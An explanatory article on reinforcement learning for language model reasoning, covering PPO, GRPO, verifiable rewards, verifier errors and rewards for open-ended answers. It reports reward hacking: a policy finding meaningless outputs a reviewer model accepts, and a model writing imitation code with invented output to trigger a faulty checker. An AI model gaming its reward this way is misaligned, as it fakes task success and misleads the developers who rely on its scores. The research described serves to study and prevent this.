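# Task order and verifiable rewards in reinforcement learning for language model reasoning

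## How language models are trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then usually on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning tends to come last, and since 2025 it has been a standard way to make models better at mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps of reasoning.

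Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer. For some questions, a short program can supply the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the known answer or by running the model's code against tests. For many others, such as how to explain a diagnosis to a frightened patient, no such program exists, and the reward must come from a less exact source. Research on task order studies whether developers who want one model to handle both kinds of question should train on one kind first, and which one, or mix them together.

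### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the language model is the policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In each round of training, the model receives a prompt from a dataset and samples one or more responses from this distribution, so two responses to the same prompt usually differ. A scoring procedure gives each response a reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens in high-scoring responses more probable and tokens in low-scoring responses less probable, and the next round uses the updated model.

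The Chinese company DeepSeek described a large run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each of the run's 10,400 steps, the model generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run used no worked solutions, only scores for the model's own responses. Training of this kind can therefore only build on good responses that a model already produces occasionally.

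Instead of using the raw reward, training methods base each update on the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than expected. A correct answer to a question the model always gets right is therefore no reason to change the model, while a rare success on a hard question is worth reinforcing. PPO and GRPO, the two most common methods in this literature, differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

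### PPO and the clipped ratio

Sampling responses is slow, so it would be convenient to take several optimisation steps on each batch before sampling again. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, noted that doing this with the plain method often changes the policy so much that it wrecks it. Their remedy, PPO, tracks how far each token's probability has moved since the sampling:

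ρ_t = π_new(token t) / π_old(token t)

Here π_old is the policy that wrote the responses and π_new is the policy under training. Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. With A_t for the advantage, PPO then maximises

J_PPO = average over tokens of min( ρ_t · A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. Schulman and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.30. If the advantage is positive, raising that probability increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.36. If the advantage is negative, lowering it increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.24. Because the formula takes the minimum, clipping has no effect when an update moves the probability in the wrong direction. For example, making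 a token with a negative advantage more likely still incurs the full penalty.

On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint. The second average is negative because of one task on which the unrestrained version failed badly. Clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, but the ratio can still end up outside the band. Developers also choose very different values of ε. In the first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, ε was 10, so a token's probability had to rise elevenfold before the clip took effect.

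### GRPO and the group average

PPO gets its expected reward from a value function, a second network that trains alongside the policy and predicts, from a partly written response, how much reward will follow. For language models this is awkward. The value function is typically about as large as the policy, with the memory bill to match, and it has to make a prediction at every token although the reward usually arrives only at the last one. Zhihong Shao and colleagues gave both reasons in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for doing without it. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of G responses to the same question and lets the group's own average stand in for the expectation:

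A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the reward of response i and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If a model gives four responses to a mathematics question and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is about 1.73 for the right response and −0.58 for each wrong one. (Software that divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5.) In the basic version, every token of a response receives that response's advantage, so the tokens of a false step also receive about 1.73 if the final answer is right.

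Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the general case for rewards of 1 and 0. If a share p of the responses is right, GRPO gives each right one √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). With three right out of four, each right answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to responses whose result is rare in the group, such as the only right answer to a hard question or the only wrong answer to an easy one.

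When all the responses are right, or all wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. *AgentMath* (2025), on a model that solves mathematics problems with tools, adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage in such a group zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards these groups. Both methods have much the same effect on learning, because a question contributes only while the current model sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong. Which questions contribute therefore depends on the model's earlier training. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences between graded scores, which matters when a run combines open-ended tasks with checkable ones.

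### The penalty for drifting

Clipping compares the policy only with its own recent past. Over thousands of rounds, small permitted changes can add up to a model that writes quite differently from the one that training began with. Most of the early recipes therefore include a second restraint, a penalty on the distance from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

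KL(π‖π_ref) = average of log( π(response) / π_ref(response) ), over responses sampled from π

It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they part. The GRPO objective is then

J_GRPO = average over responses and tokens of min( ρ · A , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

with β setting the strength of the penalty. In practice *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence token by token as π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1. A token whose probability has gone from 0.30 in the reference model to 0.36 contributes about 0.016 to the estimate, and one that has gone from 0.30 to 0.90 contributes about 0.43, so small shifts cost next to nothing.

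The strength of this penalty varies widely. Its coefficient β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, which also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Several later recipes omit the penalty, including *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum*, which do so to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). When a model is trained in stages without the penalty, nothing in the objective ties it during the second stage to what it could do at the end of the first.

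### What the reward measures

These formulas do not specify where the rewards come from, and there are two main approaches. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, and the reward model scores the policy's output. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is the best-known early example. It used PPO and added a KL penalty at every token, because a policy that trains long enough against a reward model starts to exploit that model's mistakes.

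Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model used in RLHF with a check on the response. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the reward is a constant 10 if the response passes the check and zero if it fails. The rest of the objective, including the KL penalty, is the same as in RLHF. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) also distinguishes RLVR from preference-based training by its rule-based or programmatic verifier.

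RLHF rewards responses that people would probably prefer, while RLVR rewards responses that pass a test. A fluent, confident, but wrong solution may score well under RLHF but gets no reward under RLVR. RLVR gives full reward to a correct answer even when the reasoning before it is muddled, because its rules check only what they were written to check. DeepSeek accepted this limit and used no neural reward model on reasoning tasks because it had found such models vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

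The choice of reward is independent of the choice between PPO and GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a trained reward model, and *Tulu 3* used PPO with verifiable rewards. The literature sometimes conflates the two choices. For example, *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Rui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists rule-based rewards as one of two features that distinguish GRPO from PPO.

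### Closed-ended and open-ended questions

Whether a program can check an answer depends on the question, and sometimes on its wording. In *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) had clinical trainees write questions about scans and rephrase one another's. One pair of questions is about the same finding. The first, "Are the lesions ring-enhancing?" (do they show a bright rim after an injection of contrast dye?), is closed-ended, so a program can mark the answer by comparing a single word. The second, "How would you describe the abnormalities?", is open-ended. A good reply might begin with the number of lesions, their position or what they suggest, and no list of acceptable sentences would cover every good reply.

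A closed-ended question has a fixed set of answers or one checkable answer. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* counts questions with yes-or-no, multiple-choice or numeric answers as closed-ended. An open-ended question has many different good answers and no complete rule for checking them.

Not all authors use "open-ended" and "closed-ended" as defined above, and the difference affects how to read their results. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) removed the options from multiple-choice exam questions, on which a model can guess. One resulting problem describes a 51-year-old man with worsening breathlessness, an irregular heart rhythm and a dilated left ventricle, and asks for the most likely cause of his heart condition. They call the format open-ended, but the question has one right answer, chronic supraventricular tachycardia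 (a persistently fast heart rhythm), so it is closed-ended by our definition. Rui and colleagues trained on "open-ended" reference answers with an average length of about five tokens. From an experiment on such short answers, we can learn something about recall without a list of options, but rather little about reasoning in prose.

### Origins

The idea of training in a planned order is much older than these language models. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) gave it its usual name in *Curriculum Learning* and formally defined it as a sequence of training distributions that favours easy examples at first, grows steadily more varied, and ends on the full target distribution. They traced the idea to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 work on teaching a simple grammar to a neural network. In one of their experiments, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, and it did best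 on new images after spending the first half of the available training time on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024 and reported 51.7% on a benchmark of competition problems, a good score for a small open model at the time but long since surpassed. *Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR that November. It credits earlier work with the practice of rewarding matched answers in mathematics and reports modest gains (from 84.3% to 87.6% on school word problems for its 8-billion-parameter model). *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based rewards at scale in January 2025, and its success did much to make that combination popular.

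### The question of order

Bengio and colleagues ordered examples of a single task from easy to hard. Developers today may train a model on different kinds of tasks, including checkable ones, such as mathematics with an answer key or code with tests, and open-ended ones, such as medical advice or fiction. They can start with the checkable tasks, start with the open-ended tasks, or mix both throughout training, which is called joint training.

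Task order could matter because all the tasks change the same parameters, and because the model trains on responses it generates itself, so earlier batches affect the responses in later ones. Training on mathematics first might teach the model to work through problems carefully before it trains on questions with less precise rewards. It might also reinforce habits that produce answers that match an answer key but poor explanations. A later stage might undo some of what the first one taught.

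Some evidence suggests that task order affects results. In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one model on code, then mathematics, then general questions, then creative writing, and report an average gain of 6.2% over joint training. Rui and colleagues also got better results by starting with closed-ended questions than by training on a mixture. But higher benchmark scores could accompany quite different changes in how a model reasons when no answer key exists. Which tasks should come first, and does the order that produces the best scores also produce the best free-form reasoning?

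## What a rule-based reward can and cannot verify

Developers who train on checkable questions first rely on those questions to give a more accurate reward than open-ended ones do. The accuracy depends on the check, because every rule tests something slightly different from what its developers care about. The difference is much larger when the rule checks a multiple-choice letter than when it checks a formal proof.

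### What each kind of check establishes

The simplest check compares a final answer with an answer key. The model is prompted to put its answer in a fixed place, usually inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command. A program extracts that string, which is a single letter for a multiple-choice question, removes differences in spacing and notation, and compares the result with the key. A reward of 1 means the two strings match after this cleanup, so the answer is right if the key is right.

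The same quantity can be written in many ways, so checkers for mathematics often also test whether two expressions are symbolically equivalent. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) examines a checker that first compares the strings, then the numerical values, and then uses computer algebra to test whether the expressions are equal. A reward of 1 establishes that they are equal under the checker's rules, including any rounding it tolerates. This checker tolerates differences of up to one part in 10,000, which is harmless for a measurement but means that it wrongly accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is a count of 10,000.

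For code, the reward program runs the model's solution on unit tests, each with an input and an expected result. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes the usual binary reward, which is 1 only if every test passes, from a reward equal to the share of tests passed, which still gives 0.9 to code that fails one test in ten. A binary reward of 1 establishes that the code behaved as expected on the tested inputs.

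A program can also check whether a response follows some instructions. If the prompt sets a limit of 100 words, it can count the words in the response, but a reward of 1 shows only that the response is short enough, so an empty response would pass. Developers also reward models for placing their reasoning and answer between required tags. That reward shows that the tags are present, regardless of the text between them.

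Machine-checked proofs are the strictest case. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel verifies each step. A reward of 1 establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a mismatch in a problem about the smallest period of a sequence. The Lean version required that no smaller number be a period, but under its definitions zero always counts as a period. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and because anything follows from a contradiction, the "theorem" had a trivial proof. The paper's automatic search of 13 versions of five benchmarks raised 4,833 warnings and mechanically confirmed 398 of them as defects, such as statements that are false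 or vacuously true. The paper also describes a bug in Lean, since repaired, that let at least three unproved results from a trained model count as proved.

Whether a rule-based check exists can depend on the form of the answer. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model on past programming and mathematics contests. They scored its code with official test cases. Its mathematical proofs were in ordinary prose, so a former olympiad gold medallist had to grade them, except for one long solution that a language model graded.

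### Right answers that get no reward

A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects. If the answer key has 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a checker that only compares strings gives no reward. A checker also gives no reward for a correct answer that it fails to find in the response. To measure such errors, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and ran four widely used checkers on the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The DeepSeekMath project's checker rejected about a quarter of the rewrites that involved fractions and decimals.

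Most failures had more trivial causes. In the default setting of Math-Verify, a popular library, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. Xin's percentages are not error rates for a real training run, because models produce some of these variants more often than others.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on real responses to questions from four mathematics training sets. The standard was GPT-4o's verdicts, which agreed closely with those of two human annotators. On responses from a strong reasoning model, the checkers had a precision of at least 99%, so nearly every answer they accepted was right. Their recall, the share of right answers they accepted, ranged from 78% to 95% depending on the checker and dataset. In one case, an answer of 45° was rejected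 because the answer key had π/4. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, recall was only 35% to 58%. Recall was also lower on responses from stronger models, partly because they solve questions with more complicated answers.

These errors can remove whole questions from training. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong, and two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right. This is a share of the rejected responses, so it is not comparable with the recall figures above. Early in one GRPO run, the checker found no right response for about half of the questions, while the language models found none for 35%. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every reward is zero, so the model could not learn from the questions that make up the difference, even though it could sometimes answer them.

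Software repair has its own kind of false negative, in which a correct fix fails tests that the model cannot see. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training collection in which the model reads a bug report and hidden tests check its fix. Two language models looked for tests that might be unfair. They then wrote an alternative fix that followed the bug report, and the audit counted an error only if the tests rejected this fix. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. One such test calls a private function that is not mentioned in the bug report. Whether an alternative fix is reasonable is a matter of judgement, and two human reviewers both agreed with the models on 33 of 45 sampled cases.

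The errors were most common in the tasks that looked hardest. In one training set drawn from the collection, 74% of the tasks the base model never solved in eight attempts were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Any curriculum that ranks tasks by how often a model succeeds would therefore rank many tasks as hard because their tests are bad. When Zhang and colleagues trained on audited tasks of matched difficulty, scores on two held-out benchmarks were 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher.

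### Wrong answers that get a reward

A false positive is a wrong answer that the check accepts. Huang and colleagues' precision figures show that false positives are rare when a rule compares final answers in mathematics. They are much more common in code, where a few tests cannot cover every input. In the SWE-Gym audit, 26.1% of the 1,854 distinct fixes that passed the tests were wrong, and it was unclear whether another 37.3% were correct. One wrong fix handled the reported case in a data-analysis library but ignored an option that users can set.

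Adding tests helps, but the new tests can be flawed too. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a problem where automatically generated tests caught a wrong solution, but their inputs were so demanding that most correct solutions ran out of time.

Another option is to have a language model review the answers that the rules reject, since it can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. On those answers, the small general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues tried had an average precision of 66% to 84%. Adding one of these models to the rules during training still raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. Fine-tuning the reviewer for its task made it more accurate on labelled examples, but late in training the policy found meaningless outputs that the reviewer accepted. The reward rose while true accuracy fell, and even the best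 version of the policy scored only 55.6. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classes such reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, in which the model actively exploits a weakness rather than benefiting from it by accident.

The evidence on how much false positives harm training is mixed. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, put deliberate errors into a checker for decimal arithmetic. Rejecting right answers in a certain format only delayed learning. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, nearly every response earned a reward by about step 50 and progress stopped. When it accepted any response that contained the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code with invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.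 *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) also reports early stagnation or collapse in code training, from both false negatives and false positives.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found much less harm from errors that occur naturally. It compared training on short Python exercises using the roughly three tests that come with each one against training with a stricter set of about 105 per exercise. The weak tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the strict ones, and an audit confirmed that nearly half of these were wrong. Yet after 400 steps, the model trained on the weak tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new exercises. The SWE-Gym researchers likewise detected no change in held-out scores when they added tests to catch false positives.

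These results are probably compatible. A false positive does the most damage when one easy habit triggers it on many questions, as the word "python" did. A missing test in a single exercise rewards a particular bug, and the model learns little from it that carries over to other exercises. Zhang's models also had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model in a longer run might find more to exploit.

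### Lucky guesses

A checker can produce false positives even when it works correctly. If a question has four options, a model that knows nothing has a 25% chance of a reward. If it guesses in eight sampled responses, the chance that at least one is rewarded is 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%. On average, two of the eight are right. When exactly two are, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of about 1.73, which also applies to the reasoning before the guess.

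Over many questions, much of this effect cancels out. A phrase that has no bearing on the answer will appear three times as often before wrong guesses as before right ones, but the negative advantage for a wrong guess is a third the size of the positive advantage for a right one. The effect on the answer letter doesn't cancel in this way if the model sees the same question repeatedly, because it can learn that the answer is C without learning why.

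Guessing is harder to spot when a model can work out some of the answers. Suppose a model works out the answer to a four-option question 40% of the time and guesses at random otherwise. It will be right 55% of the time, and about 27% of its right answers will be guesses. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model trained with GRPO, lists as a significant limitation that the model can reach the right letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning.

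Guessing is less likely to earn a reward when a question has no answer options. If the answer is a number with 1,000 equally plausible values, eight guesses earn a reward less than 1% of the time. This supports Chen and colleagues' decision to remove the options from medical exam questions. A drawback of methods that turn open-ended questions into multiple choice is that they make correct guesses more likely.

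### Three claims about a correct response

A high score on checkable questions can look like evidence of good reasoning. But there are three separate claims one could make about a response: that its answer is right, that its reasoning is valid, and that the reasoning produced the answer. An answer check tests only the first. (In a formal proof the reasoning is the answer, so the kernel tests the first two together.)

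Right answers with invalid reasoning are easy to find. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model chose the correct option in a question about magnets after stating that one pair attracts, although the picture shows the pair repelling. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases in mathematics by how the error escapes notice. A model may find x = −5 instead of 5, which doesn't affect the answer if the question asks for the absolute value. Or it may write several confused steps and then state the correct result without deriving it.

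Two measurements suggest that correct answers often come from flawed reasoning, although both concern older models. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which used Claude as the judge, found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. *FAPO* (2025) found that the share stayed at around 30% during a training run while accuracy rose. It also argues that flawed solutions can be useful early on, because they let a model reach right answers before it can do so through sound reasoning. If so, rewarding them is a mistake mainly later in training.

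The third claim is about what caused the answer, which cannot be established by reading the response. A model may recognise the answer at once and then write a valid argument for it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a test for hidden influences in which the experimenter adds a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model then chooses that option without mentioning the hint in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. Another method is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

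### Checking the steps as well as the answer

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to extend rule-based rewards to the second claim. Their method, verifiable process supervision (VPS), rewards individual statements in the reasoning when a program can confirm them. They tested it mainly on chess, where the model sees a position and must find the best move. The chess engine Stockfish supplied the correct evaluations.

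Programs cannot easily pick out claims from free prose, so the method begins by teaching the model a template. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 10,000 synthetic analyses. Each analysis goes through three candidate moves and states what the move captures, whether it gives check or leads to checkmate, how the game might continue, how large the advantage is and how likely the player is to win. Because each claim has a predictable place and wording, simple pattern matching can extract it. The reward during reinforcement learning is then

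R = R_format + R_answer + λ · (w_1 r_1 + … + w_K r_K)

Each r_k is a score from 0 to 1 for one type of claim, each w_k is its weight, and λ sets the importance of the reasoning as a whole. A stated chance of winning, for example, earns full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure, about half if it is 5 points off, and nothing if it is more than 10 points off. A missing claim earns nothing. Another score depends on whether the model's final move is the one it gave the best chance of winning. The weights shift towards the types of claim the model still gets wrong. Recognising a check became easy within 20 steps, and its weight fell from one seventh to the minimum of 0.05, while the weight for predicting the continuation rose to 0.24.

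The comparison was with ordinary GRPO from the same starting point, which rewarded only the format and the final move.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Average error in stated chance of winning | Chosen move fits the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Template only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Template, then GRPO on the answer | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
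| Qwen3-8B | Template, then VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Template only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Template, then GRPO on the answer | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Template, then VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the final answer more than doubled how often the models found the best move, but it made their written analysis worse. In the Llama model, more than two thirds of the final choices no longer followed from the analysis before them. Violations of the required format stayed at or below 0.3%, so checking the tags would not have detected the problem. With VPS, the models found the best move as often as with the answer-only reward, and their analysis was better than before reinforcement learning.

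Some of the deterioration probably comes from missing estimates, each of which the evaluation counts as an error of 100 points. When a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO on the answer, its average error reached exactly 100 points, as would happen if it had stopped giving estimates. Skipping a step that the reward ignores is less worrying than stating falsehoods, though neither leaves an analysis that a reader could use. The comparison also favors VPS, because the table measures what VPS rewards.

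On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a much smaller model showed a similar but less uniform pattern. GRPO with a reward based on the answer raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, while the share of responses whose final answer matched their own reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. The share of correct arithmetic within the steps rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%, although the paper's abstract suggests that it fell. It fell only in a second experiment with a base model. VPS reached 76.3% accuracy, with 90.5% of the arithmetic correct and 88.9% of the answers matching the reasoning.

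Kim and colleagues also tested the third claim by editing each model's analysis of chess positions before it gave its move. When they changed which candidate move had the highest stated chance of winning, the VPS model changed its move in 93.6% of positions. The model trained on the answer alone did so in 41.5%, so its moves evidently depended much less on the estimates it had written down.

To verify reasoning, a rule-based reward needs a template for the reasoning and an independent way to check each type of claim in it. An engine can check claims about a chess position, and a calculator can check arithmetic. But an argument can be invalid even if every statement in it is true. For example, "12 × 4 = 48" passes the arithmetic check even when the problem called for division. In open-ended medical advice, a program might confirm a dosage or a date, but not much more.

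## How open-ended answers are given a reward

When no program can check an answer, developers can compare it with a reference answer, rewrite the question so that a program can grade it, or have a second model judge the answer, with or without a list of criteria. Comparison with a reference is still mechanical, but it mostly checks wording. A model's judgment predicts what a person, or a stronger model, would think of the answer. All of these rewards are open to reward hacking.

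### Word overlap with a reference

The method that takes the least compute counts the words a response shares with a reference answer. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is based on the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference. BLEU-1 counts only single words, while the usual version also counts sequences of up to four. A response consisting of one word from the reference would otherwise score perfectly, so BLEU multiplies the score by a penalty of e^(1 − r/c) when the response's length c is below the reference's length r. ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the response. BERTScore compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent words in context, so a synonym can count as a near match.

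Rui and colleagues, whose medical model answers questions about images, combined all three:

R_open = (λ/2) · (BLEU-1 + ROUGE-1) + (1 − λ) · BERTScore

With λ set to 0.7, the two word counts each have a weight of 0.35 and BERTScore has a weight of 0.30. This reward makes up 80% of the total, and the other 20% is for correct formatting.

Suppose the reference is "left pleural effusion", which means fluid around the left lung. The response "no left pleural effusion" means the opposite, but three of its four words are in the reference, so its BLEU-1 is 0.75. Its ROUGE-1 recall is 1 because it contains every word of the reference. The response "fluid around the left lung" is correct but shares only the word "left", so it scores 0.2 on BLEU-1 and 0.33 on ROUGE-1 recall. BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 alone give the wrong response a reward of 0.61, while the correct one would get only 0.49 even with a perfect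 BERTScore of 1, so GRPO would favour the wrong response if the model sampled both.

Short references make this problem worse, because a single word can decide the meaning. They can also describe different things for the same question. Rui and colleagues found that the reference for "How was the image taken?" might be "CT" or "axial" (the plane of the slice). If the reference is "axial", a response of "CT" gets no credit for overlap. Rui and colleagues had a larger model revise such questions and answers before training.

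Overlap with a reference answer works better on long answers. A long response can hardly match the reference's headings, names and figures without getting much of the content right. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU scores with users' recorded preferences on about 900 pairs of chatbot responses, using reference answers written by language models. With five references, BLEU matched the users' preferences 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always picking the longer response. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look different. As a reward for GRPO, BLEU raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for the reward model.

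In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got weaker results with BLEU than Chang and colleagues did. On the five benchmarks Jiang and colleagues used, the same base model scored 31.6 when trained with BLEU as the reward and 37.3 when trained with a reward model. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference between the two papers. Jiang and colleagues sampled questions at random, while Chang and colleagues used the 5,000 on which the model's first attempts had the lowest BLEU scores, which worked better for them than a random selection.

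### Key terms in the right order

Jiang and colleagues wanted to keep the mechanical comparison but ignore words that don't matter. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that a good answer must cover and picks out the reference's keywords for each point. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program finds them in the response and scores each key point as

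LCS(reference keywords, response keywords) / max(number in reference, number in response)

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of keywords that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has "fever", "cough" and "antibiotics", a response with the same keywords in that order scores 1. A response that puts "cough" before "fever" scores 2/3. One that lists all three keywords four times scores 3/12, because the repetitions increase the denominator. The content reward is the average score over the key points, using the best match among three references for each. A separate style reward comes from small Python programs, also written by GPT-4o-mini, that check features such as length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

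With this reward, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 31.1 on the five open-ended benchmarks. The same model scored 28.8 with a reward model, 28.3 with GPT-4o-mini grading against a list of criteria, 23.8 with BLEU and 11.0 with random rewards. Supervised fine-tuning reached 30.5, only slightly less, but used ten times as many examples. The method also worked well alongside verifiable rewards. When half the training questions were mathematics problems with an answer key, the model did as well on mathematics as after training on mathematics alone (51.9) and still scored 30.7 on the open-ended benchmarks.

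The order of the keywords turned out to be essential. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the share of keywords present, the average fell from 31.1 to 17.8 because the model wrote extremely long responses to include more of them. The full version prevents this, but it checks only that a response covers the same topics as the reference in roughly the same order and format. It doesn't check meaning, so "antibiotics are unnecessary" still matches the keyword "antibiotics".

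### Turning the question into a choice

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, kept exact marking by changing the task. They started from about 20,000 prompts, each with two responses, one of which the dataset marks as better. The policy sees the prompt and both responses in random order, reasons about them, and answers A or B. A rule then compares the letter with the dataset's preference. (Omni-Thinker also uses multiple choice, with added wrong options called distractors.)

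The policy gets practice in judging answers but none in writing them. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on these choices, the final responses became very short, so the researchers added a conventional reward-model objective, with a weight of 0.1, on a small set of ordinary prompts.

The average score of a 14-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length rose from 32.66 to 40.76 on seven benchmarks. Training with the reward model alone raised it to 37.47. The extra preference data probably doesn't explain the gain, because direct preference optimisation, which fits the model to the same pairs without sampling new responses, reached only 33.77. Practice in comparing answers seems to have helped the model write them. But for a model without prior training in long reasoning, the advantage over training with the reward model alone was only 0.50 points.

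With only two options, random guesses earn a reward half the time. The answer key is also a set of opinions, so if the annotators tended to prefer longer or more flattering responses, the policy is rewarded for learning to prefer them too. The rule can check exactly whether the policy predicted a recorded preference, but not whether the preferred answer was better.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, often written for one particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. A judge model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

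R = (w_1 c_1 + … + w_K c_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and c_k is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not. A verifiable reward is the special case of a single criterion that a program can check.

One of their questions asks how much bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours, given his weight and blood values. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria with a weight of 1.0 each (applying the formula and recommending about 150), three important ones at 0.7 each, an optional one at 0.3, and a "pitfall" at 0.9 for leaving out the risk of overcorrection. The weights add up to 5.3. A response that applies the formula to the right data but recommends the full 780 at once could meet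 one essential and one important criterion, for a reward of 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. This is a low score for a dangerous answer, but GRPO would still give the response a positive advantage if the rest of the group did worse.

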